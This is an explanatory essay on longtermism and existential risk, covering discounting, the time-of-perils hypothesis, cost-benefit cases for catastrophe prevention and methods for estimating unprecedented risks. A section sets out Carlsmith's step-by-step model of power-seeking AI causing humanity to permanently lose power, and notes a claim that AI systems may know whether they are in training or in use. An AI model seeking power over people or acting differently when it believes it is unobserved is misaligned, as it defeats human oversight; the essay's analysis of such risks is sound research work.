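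The third premise is that some choices made today change the chance that these people will exist or live well. If an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, the expected loss among the roughly eight billion people alive today is eight deaths, which a valuable experiment might justify. Including Sagan's 500 trillion people raises the expected loss to about 500,000 lives, which very few experiments could justify.

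Bostrom concludes from such numbers that safety matters far more than speed, even though every year of delay postpones an enormous benefit. If a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years, starting ten million years late would make it lose 1% of that time, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk that it never starts. By the same arithmetic, postponing a dangerous line of research for a year is worthwhile if doing so lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion.

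Bostrom had already proposed such a rule, called maxipok, in 2002, and he restated it in 2013. Under maxipok, people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Some longtermists think the rule leaves out too much. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make every later period 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing control over citizens. Under maxipok, creating this government would be the right choice, even though it would lower the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, if a good future is worth 1.

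The maxipok rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because a permanent dictator, for example, could create almost any kind of society. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of their paper, objects that Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions. That is fair, but the dictator example matters for research policy because people often propose permanent controls to protect against a temporary danger.

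### The constant-risk model

Protecting a long future is only worth a lot if humanity is likely to have one. A project might prevent a catastrophe this century only for a different one to happen in the next. Ord analysed this problem with a simple model, which the philosopher David Thorstad develops in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − *r*)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − *r*)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

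$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots$$

Multiplying everything by (1 − *r*) produces the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from the original leaves *rV* = *v*(1 − *r*), and therefore

$$V = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *V* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

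$$fr \times \left(v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r}\right) = fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk *r* has cancelled out. When the risk is higher, the project removes more danger, but the future it protects is shorter in the same proportion. If *r* is 20% and the project cuts it by a tenth, the gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*, or a tenth of a century. If *r* is 0.1%, the gain is 0.0001 × 1,000*v*, which is also 0.1*v*.

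Ten extra years of civilisation would be a huge benefit, but the gain from reducing the risk can never exceed one century, however long the future might be. A project that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century of civilisation. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good than that.

More generous assumptions raise the gain less than one might expect. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the gain in the 20% case rises to 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5*v*. If every century has the same value but the project cuts the risk by a tenth in all of them, not just this one, the gain is about 0.56*v*. The gain becomes very large only when the risk is low. With squared growth and a risk of 0.02% per century, a 10% cut this century is worth about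 five million *v*. Believing that the risk is high therefore weakens the case for treating its reduction as astronomically important, although many people believe both.

### The time of perils

The usual way to combine the two views is to suppose that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. This idea, called the time of perils hypothesis, goes back to Sagan. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v* instead of 5*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains 0.02 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*, 200 times as much as before.

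More generally, if the danger lasts *N* centuries and the risk then falls to *s*, the gain is

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-s)}{s}$$

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of the safe period. The table gives the total in centuries for a 10% cut in this century's risk, when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

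| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk this century has a large long-run benefit only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have only about a 1% chance of surviving twenty centuries, so helping it survive the first would rarely change the long-run outcome.

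Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to manage its technology. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may yet learn patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by as much as the hypothesis requires, which is 200-fold in the example. Unity would help, because a government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the loss from a catastrophe. But a country with 5% of the world's population already bears 5% of that loss, so uniting with every other country would make prevention at most 20 times as important to its government.

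Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument from 2020 is more precise. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. In the model, risk δ rises with consumption *C* and falls with the output of the safety sector *H*:

$$\delta_t = \delta\, C_t^{\epsilon} H_t^{-\beta}$$

If consumption does not raise risk much faster than safety work lowers it, a society that uses its resources in the best way eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has two main doubts. The greatest dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct one towards it. Countries also tend to underfund protection that benefits everyone,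 so they may not spend as much as the model recommends.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, but people could not build them for many millennia.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that is now most discussed, that AI could end the dangerous period. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, breaks this version of the argument into 18 premises, including that AI is dangerous now, that people can build AI that does what they intend, that such AI would remove all other major risks and keep them low, and that the resulting future would be good. Bernard considers all the premises controversial and thinks it reasonable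 to give the whole argument a low probability. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the others, the chance that all 18 are true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be about 2%. Bernard accepts that some of the premises may be unnecessary, which would raise these figures.

The premise that capable, planning AI systems are possible looks much more secure in December 2026 than it did in 2023. How AI would affect other risks is still a guess. It might speed up dangerous biology as much as it helps with defence.

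The hypothesis can still matter to someone who is unsure of it. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the 20-century case and a 90% chance to constant risk should expect a gain of about 2.1 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it will not. If the later risk is one in ten million per century, humanity can expect to last about a billion years, and the 10% cut adds 200,000 centuries to its expected future. Even a 1% credence in that case adds 2,000 centuries to the expected gain.

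Thorstad's result is therefore decisive against anyone who is confident the risk will always be high. It has less force against people who are unsure, because the safest future they take seriously contributes most of the expected value. There is hardly any evidence about how likely that future is. If they assign it only a tiny probability, the calculation resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a minute chance of a vast reward determines what to do.

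### Do only people who will exist anyway matter?

Person-affecting views count only how well life goes for people who exist or will exist anyway, so extinction would not wrong the people it prevented from being born. It would still be terrible for the people it killed. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people, and concluded that someone with this view should treat preventing it as very important, but not as more important than everything else. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, multiplies a 3% chance of extinction over a century by a population of ten billion to get 300 million expected deaths, probably more than malaria and the other diseases of poverty will cause in that time.

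Bostrom also suggests that some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation, perhaps because researchers learn to stop ageing. If so, they have an enormous personal stake in humanity's survival, but also a reason to hurry, since many of them will die of old age if medical research is slow. A funder who counts only existing people might therefore speed up research that a funder who also counts future people would delay. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of such breakthroughs in our lifetimes below about 1%, but his main reason is that technological forecasts are often wrong, which is weak support for any particular number.

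One difficulty for person-affecting views is that almost any large policy changes who exists after a few generations, because it affects who meets whom and when they have children. If a reckless policy makes the twenty-third century miserable, the people living then cannot complain that they would have been better off without it, since they would not have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore little wrong with the policy, a conclusion most people would find hard to accept.

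### Discounting later benefits

Governments usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, saving one life now counts as much as saving 19 lives in a century or about 2.6 million lives in 500 years. At that rate, almost nothing that happens after a few centuries can affect a decision.

One reason to discount future benefits is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this, since a person who suffers in 500 years will suffer just as much as one who suffers today. Another reason is that the benefit may never arrive. Longtermists can accept this reason. The constant-risk model already includes it, because a 20% risk of extinction per century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. Thorstad observes that people who think extinction risk is high can therefore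 place only modest value on the far future without any pure time preference.

The right rate for this purpose is hard to know, and averaging the candidate rates can mislead. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005% at Stern's rate and 37% at a rate ten times lower. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect an 18% chance, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.017% a year. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out, this is much closer to Ng's estimate than to Stern's.

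### Can anyone foresee the effects?

People may be unable to influence the far future predictably, even if it matters enormously. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, notes how hard it is to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their choices even a few centuries ahead. Societies may also be chaotic, like the weather, so that differences too small to measure eventually lead to very different outcomes. If there is a 1% chance each year that some unrelated event wipes out the difference a project has made, that difference will last about a century on average, even if civilisation lasts a million years.

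Tarsney compared long-term projects with projects that help people soon, using two models in which it gets harder to make a predictable difference further into the future. Someone who simply maximises expected value should usually prefer the long-term projects. But on some plausible views of the world, this is only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits.

Preventing extinction avoids part of this problem. Extinction is permanent, and we can know that it would prevent humanity's distant future without knowing what that future would be like. But the benefit of preventing it can disappear if another catastrophe follows, so this reply also depends on the later risk being low. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that some other events this century could have permanent effects, such as the creation of a lasting world government or decisions about who controls advanced AI. Claims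 about permanent effects are much harder to support for most research. A virologist may be able to show that an experiment could start a pandemic, but no one can show that a discovery in chemistry will improve people's values a thousand years from now.

### Whose values should decide?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that a small group of scholars has built its own values into the study of existential risk. The three values they identify are total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being; transhumanism, the view that there is value in humans becoming enhanced beings; and strong longtermism. Few people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet the field has received hundreds of millions of dollars and influenced the United Nations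 and the British government.

These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2013 paper treats a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as existential, so a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major inventions would be in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. The values can also affect the remedies people propose. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord's *The Precipice* names AI as the greatest risk but recommends safety research instead of delaying AI development. That example is now weak, since Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence and is still a longtermist.

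Ord answers the broader objection by saying that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time to decide what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot wait, because making humanity safe already requires them to choose between values, such as when they decide how much surveillance to accept. They suggest studying how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, and letting citizens deliberate about which risks to take. They don't claim that an unpopular moral theory must be false, and they accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. Their objection therefore has most force when the supposed catastrophe is stagnation or an undesirable society. A longtermist could also point out that the future people with most at stake cannot attend citizens' assemblies.

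### The case from people now alive

Governments may not need to resolve these disputes before they act. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. Since at least five of every nine people would die, an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

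They then consider a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- A 0.1-point cut saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
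- If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, whose share is worth $517 billion.

The programme's benefits therefore cover its cost even if future generations and foreigners are given no weight. The benefits are over 20 times the cost under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic: a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

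The weak point is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which they defend as plausible without estimating it in detail. Counting only living Americans, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.08 points. This is about 4% of the risk they assume, which seems achievable. But if the true risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove over 40% of it to break even. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it can draw on experience. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Reducing their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

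Strong longtermists would spend much more on reducing risk than cost-benefit analysis recommends. Shulman and Thornley think most of the extra money would achieve little, because cost-benefit analysis already justifies the best measures, and each additional measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would remove half a percentage point. A monitoring system that halves the second chance would remove half a point on its own, but only a quarter of a point once the laboratories are safer. Strong longtermists might also cut pensions and medical care to pay for small reductions in risk, and voters would not accept such cuts for long.

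The two approaches also have different priorities. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, so people who want to save lives now give preventing full-scale nuclear war a higher priority than longtermists do. Longtermists give a higher priority to refuges, which would let a few people survive a catastrophe and rebuild but would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Support might grow if people thought about the question more. In a 2019 survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but this rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

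The two views differ most on research with a tiny chance of causing extinction. At $11.8 million per life, the eight expected deaths from the one-in-a-billion experiment would cost about $94 million. An analyst who counts only people now alive could approve the experiment if its results were worth more than that, while a strong longtermist would almost certainly refuse.

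## How to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened

The eight expected deaths in that example follow from a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, which no one can look up. An analyst has to define the event, search the past for anything similar, break the event into steps that are easier to judge, and decide how to express the remaining uncertainty. The estimate needs to be only as precise as its use requires. Rowe and Beard (2018) note in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that an insurer may need an actual number, while a policy-maker choosing between two hazards may only need to know which is more likely.

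### Fix the event, the conditions and the period

People who disagree about "the risk from AI" are often estimating different events, such as extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human influence. Estimates also vary with how the question is framed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

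An estimate also depends on what people will do about the danger. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of estimation methods, describes interviews in which the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could ever happen, but when Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason, all but one dropped the claim. The exception believed that public health services would always stop such a disease in time. Another specialist could agree about the biology and still reject that assumption. Beard, Rowe and Fox generally assume that people will go on reducing each risk about as much as they do now.

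The period is easier to handle. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in any year that humanity enters intact. If *h* is constant, the risk over *n* years and the yearly rate are related by

$$P_n = 1-(1-h)^n \qquad h = 1-(1-P_n)^{1/n}$$

A 10% risk per century is about 0.105% a year if the risk is the same every year. Dividing by 100 gives nearly the same answer here, but it is less accurate for larger risks. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, not 100%. The annual risk may also change over time. If nobody can build a mirror bacterium for 30 years, a 10% risk over the century means about 0.15% a year for the remaining 70 years.

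In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) warns against reasoning about cumulative risk over humanity's whole future instead of the risk in each period. A claim about cumulative risk can look modest yet require a very low risk per century. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk must average less than about two in a million per century.

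### Look for base rates

Humanity has never gone extinct, but its long survival limits how large the natural risk can be. With a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is

$$P(\text{survive } t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applied this formula to the fossil record. Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, but would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so if the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year. Counting from an earlier starting point lowers the upper bound on the annual risk.

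| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

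A risk of 1 in 870,000 per year is about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks, although Ord contributed to both estimates.

Other evidence roughly agrees. The highest fossil-based estimate for a typical mammal species is 1.8 extinctions per million years, only a little above the tightest ceiling in the table. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. One study estimates that very large volcanic eruptions happen about every 17,000 years, but these are evidently survivable, since people in South Africa thrived both before and after the huge Toba eruption of 74,000 years ago. If every such eruption had been fatal to humanity, our chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been less than one in 100,000.

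These ceilings apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. The risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that even natural hazards may interact with weaknesses of modern civilisation that earlier humans did not have. For new technologies, the record is far too short to give a useful ceiling. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and humanity would still have had a one in ten chance of surviving that long with a yearly extinction risk of 2.8%. A ceiling set at that level allows a 94% risk per century.

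When a catastrophe is missing from the record, analysts can count near misses. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a probability of 0.4% a year. There is a 67% chance that no such asteroid hits the Earth in a given century, and someone who counted only strikes would then estimate the rate as zero. But suppose 40 of these asteroids pass through a disc around the Earth with 100 times the planet's cross-section during that century. Ignoring gravity, one in 100 should hit the Earth, which gives the correct rate of 0.4 strikes per century. Near misses in human affairs are harder to convert into probabilities, because nobody knows what fraction of nuclear crises would have ended in war if people had acted slightly differently.

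Data on smaller disasters can help too, if we know how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Some researchers assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. An attack that kills over a billion people is a thousand times rarer than one that kills over a thousand if α is 0.5, but a million times rarer if α is 1. A handful of small attacks is too little data to choose reliably between these values.

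### Survivors and the missing catastrophes

People can only study a past that humanity survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates from the historical record therefore systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. In its main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have an eruption, and people survive on five of those and on all 50 of the others. Five of the 55 worlds with survivors had an eruption, so survivors see a frequency of about 9%, while the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

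Max Tegmark and Bostrom described an extreme version of the problem in 2005. They argued that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out events that sterilise a typical cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids this problem by using the dates at which habitable planets form. If such events were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that these events happen less than once in a billion years.

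Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic of the supervolcano example but rejects the correction. If eruptions were that frequent, humanity would have a 55% chance of surviving each period and about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of surviving a hundred of them. Long survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rarer. Let *p* be the chance of an eruption in each period and *q* the chance of surviving one. The probability of a record with *k* eruptions in *n* periods, none of them fatal, is

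$$P(\text{record}) \propto p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,q^k$$

The last factor does not depend on *p*, so it cancels when one compares possible eruption rates. The best-supported rate is still *k*/*n*, the observed frequency. With nine eruptions in 100 periods, the record is about 10¹⁷ times more probable if *p* is 9% than if *p* is 50%.

Thomas also imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on the volcano. The Martian would estimate the rate from the Earth's record in the ordinary way, and a human with the same record has essentially the same evidence. The argument is persuasive, but Thomas expects some philosophers to object that the number of observers, which depends on the eruptions, should affect the estimate.

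For natural extinction, the dispute makes little practical difference. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how a species might develop science. In the model where science arises by chance in a single step, correcting for survivor bias raised their upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. This is because if extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would have only a short history to look back on. The record becomes uninformative only if science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years to develop. They find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

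### Break the event into conditional steps

A technology that nobody has built has no record at all, so the analyst has to reason about how a disaster would come about. The probability of a chain of events is

$$P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)\times\dots$$

where the chance of each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a well-known example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power over people would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

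| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
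| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith added a little to the estimate for scenarios that do not fit the steps, and called it "highly-unstable". By May 2022 it had risen to over 10%. A moderate change of view would have been enough, such as raising only the two 40% steps to 57%. Someone who in December 2026 treats the first two steps as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, also gets about 10%.

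At a constant rate, Carlsmith's first estimate of 5% over the 49 years to 2070 and Ord's estimate of 10% per century for AI both come to about 0.105% a year. The two estimates may cover different events, because Carlsmith left out deliberate misuse, which Ord's figure may include.

The product is very sensitive to its inputs. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 60% give 5%, and few people can say with confidence whether their credence in a claim about the 2050s is 60% or 80%. The number of steps also matters. An author who gives no step more than 90% will get a much lower answer from a long list, such as Bernard's 18 premises, than from a short one, even if both describe the same event. There is no single correct list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reorganises Carlsmith's argument into a different set of claims, one of which is that some systems will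 know whether they are in training or in use.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can also give the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and has two safeguards. Each fails 10% of the time if the developer is careful and 90% of the time if the developer is reckless. Both fail 1% of the time in the first case and 81% in the second, which averages to 41%. Multiplying the safeguards' overall failure rates of 50% gives only 25%. This is too low because once the first safeguard has failed, the developer is probably reckless, and the second has an 82% chance of failing too.

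Engineers often draw such problems as a fault tree, a diagram of which failures, alone or in combination, would cause an accident. A Bayesian network can also include causes that several failures share, such as the developer's recklessness. Beard and colleagues consider Bayesian networks much better for complex systems, but the analyst must supply a probability for every link, and when evidence is scarce, the answer can depend mostly on those choices.

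Multiplying along one chain also omits other routes to the same outcome. If three independent routes each carry a 5% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A complete estimate for AI would need separate chains for misuse, careless organisations and gradual loss of influence. Blocking one route might not reduce the risk from the others.

Estimates that multiply only a few probabilities can differ widely, even when there is some historical record to draw on. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that experiments with enhanced influenza would start a pandemic, and so did the virologist Ron Fouchier. Both estimates multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of failing to contain it, but according to Beard and colleagues, the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Fouchier argued that past accidents are a poor guide because laboratories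 have become safer. When estimates differ this much, a reviewer should examine how each side chose its inputs before using either result.

### Use a distribution where one number misleads

Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The chance of surviving a century is 99% in the first case and 37% in the second, so the analyst should put the overall chance at 68%. As with Stern's and Ng's extinction rates, averaging the hazards first is a mistake. The average hazard is 0.505% a year, which implies a 60% chance of surviving the century. Over a thousand years, the correct figure is 45%, but the average hazard gives 0.6%.

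The average of the two hazard rates is right for the next year but should not be held constant after that, because each year of survival is evidence for the lower rate. After a century without a catastrophe, the analyst's credence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to 73%, and the expected hazard should fall to about 0.28% a year.

When an estimate is a wide range, policy-makers might conclude that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%, which becomes 0.1% to 99.9% over a century. They argue that an upper limit this high is a reason to pay more attention. They are right, though the top of the range is doubtful, because at a constant 7% a year there would have been only a 0.4% chance of avoiding such a war since the Soviet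 Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Analysts who combine several ranges should draw a value for each quantity at random, multiply the values, and repeat many times. This is better than multiplying all the high ends together, because if three independent quantities each have a 5% chance of exceeding their upper limit, all three will do so only once in 8,000 cases. But if one pessimistic person chose all three ranges, the errors will probably go in the same direction, and the true uncertainty will be wider than this method suggests.

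### Choose a method that fits the hazard

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. Nearly half of their sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI. They informally rated the methods for estimating likelihood and found that none was best overall. The table gives most of their ratings and summarizes where each method is useful.

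| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | A starting credence before looking at evidence |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low | Hazards with past events or smaller accidents |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Well-understood systems with separate failures |
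| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium | Systems whose failures share causes |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High | Pandemics, climate and asteroids, with expert modellers |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low | A first estimate for others to criticise |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Collecting views where no good model exists |
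| Structured expert discussion | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium | New technologies that involve several disciplines |

The arguments in the first row need almost no evidence. One version assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere from humanity's beginning to its end, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling in the last 2.5% of that span. If humanity is 200,000 years old, this means a 2.5% chance of extinction within about 5,100 years. Another version puts the risk of extinction at 20% in the next century. Because their results differ so much, such arguments deserve little weight once there is any other evidence.

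Beard and colleagues want researchers to make more use of structured discussion, in which experts explain their estimates and then revise them. They also recommend the practice of the UN's climate panel, which states how likely an outcome is and, separately, how confident its scientists are in that judgement. A 1% risk estimated from decades of measurements calls for a different response from a 1% risk that someone guessed, although both count the same in an expected-value calculation.

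### Join scenarios to loss estimates

All these methods require someone to think of the event first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of finding and pricing AI disasters that have not happened, based on the American terrorism-insurance programme. Under that programme, insurers estimate their losses from detailed imaginary attacks. In one, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday.

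Under the proposal, one team would write a similarly detailed story about an AI catastrophe, including the points at which someone could have prevented it. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate its yearly frequency λ and the average loss ξ if it occurred. An agency would add up the results, publish them and commission another story:

$$\text{Expected yearly loss} = \lambda_1\xi_1 + \lambda_2\xi_2 + \dots$$

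Suppose the underwriters expect one scenario once in 500 years, with a loss of $100 billion, and another once in 20,000 years, with a loss of $10 trillion. The first adds $200 million a year to expected losses and the second adds $500 million, but an analyst who looked only at past disasters would count neither.

Separating the writers from the underwriters should help, because people who invent a vivid story may come to find it too believable. Each added detail makes a story less probable, even if more convincing. The underwriters can also calm excessive fears by giving an implausible story a very low frequency. The agency would have to ensure that the scenarios do not overlap, or it would count some losses twice.

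Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that this process gives better estimates than relying on the past alone. But their model assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, which nobody can check without real catastrophes to compare with. The total also leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined, and a long list of priced scenarios could make an agency overconfident that it has covered everything. The method is most promising for disasters that resemble something insurers already understand, such as a failure of the power grid. For extinction, underwriters would have no comparable losses to draw on.

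## What forecasters say about catastrophe and how far to trust them

Many published probabilities of catastrophe come from asking people for their estimates. An analyst can ask domain experts, who know a hazard well but often have no record of accurate forecasts, or superforecasters, who have such a record, though mostly on questions about the next two years.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest attempt to have superforecasters and experts answer the same questions. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. They answered alone, then in teams drawn only from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and ranged from possible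 events within two years to human extinction by 2100.

The organisers could not pay anyone for being right about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already explained that ordinary forecasting contests suit the subject badly because feedback arrives slowly and good early proxies for the final outcome are hard to find. The organisers therefore offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and also predicted accurately what other participants would say. These bonuses encourage people to work hard and listen to each other, but they can't show that the group is right, because someone who perfectly predicts a shared mistake earns the full reward.

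The median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, were far apart:

| Event by 2100, from any cause | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
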